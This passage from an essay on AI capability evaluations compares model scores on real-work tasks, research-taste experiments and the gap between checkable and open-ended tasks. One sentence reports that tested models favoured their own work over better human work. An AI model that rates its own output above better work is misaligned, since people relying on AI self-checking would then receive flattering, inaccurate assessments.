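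A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra remained at 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have models check themselves.

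The two leading models were 17 points apart on this work but score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a developer who had looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the difference.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much better judgement in a narrower area. Claude Opus 5.5 chose which experiments to run in eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments throughout. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, needing about 43% as much to get as far. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

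### Is there a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable results and what it can do on open-ended ones. One reason to expect this gap is that training by reward depends on feedback. A program can check millions of attempts at a coding problem, but it can take two years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Training on such choices gets very little feedback, and that feedback may be hard to interpret.

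The results from METR and Epoch support the claim of a gap. Models that can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than three days still can't design an evaluation METR would use or plan a project to Epoch's standard.

There is less evidence that the gap is growing. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, and the top score on Epoch's work rose by 17 points in about a month. The two rates of progress are also hard to compare, because one is measured in hours, which can double indefinitely, and the other is a percentage of a grading scheme, so a score of 82% can rise by at most 18 points.

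*TasteVal* suggests that the line between the two kinds of task isn't fixed either. Choosing an experiment takes judgement, and nobody can list the right choices in advance. But each experiment produces a result within hours or days, so a model can learn from it and adjust. Open-ended tasks may become easier for AI wherever people find a way to get fast, accurate feedback, which is close to Kahneman and Klein's condition for trusting human intuition.

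AI models can fall short on routine work and still solve new problems. They fell short on Epoch's tasks, which are routine for its staff, but a model solved the unit distance problem, which had been open for 80 years. In these examples, whether anyone could check the answer mattered more than whether the problem was new.
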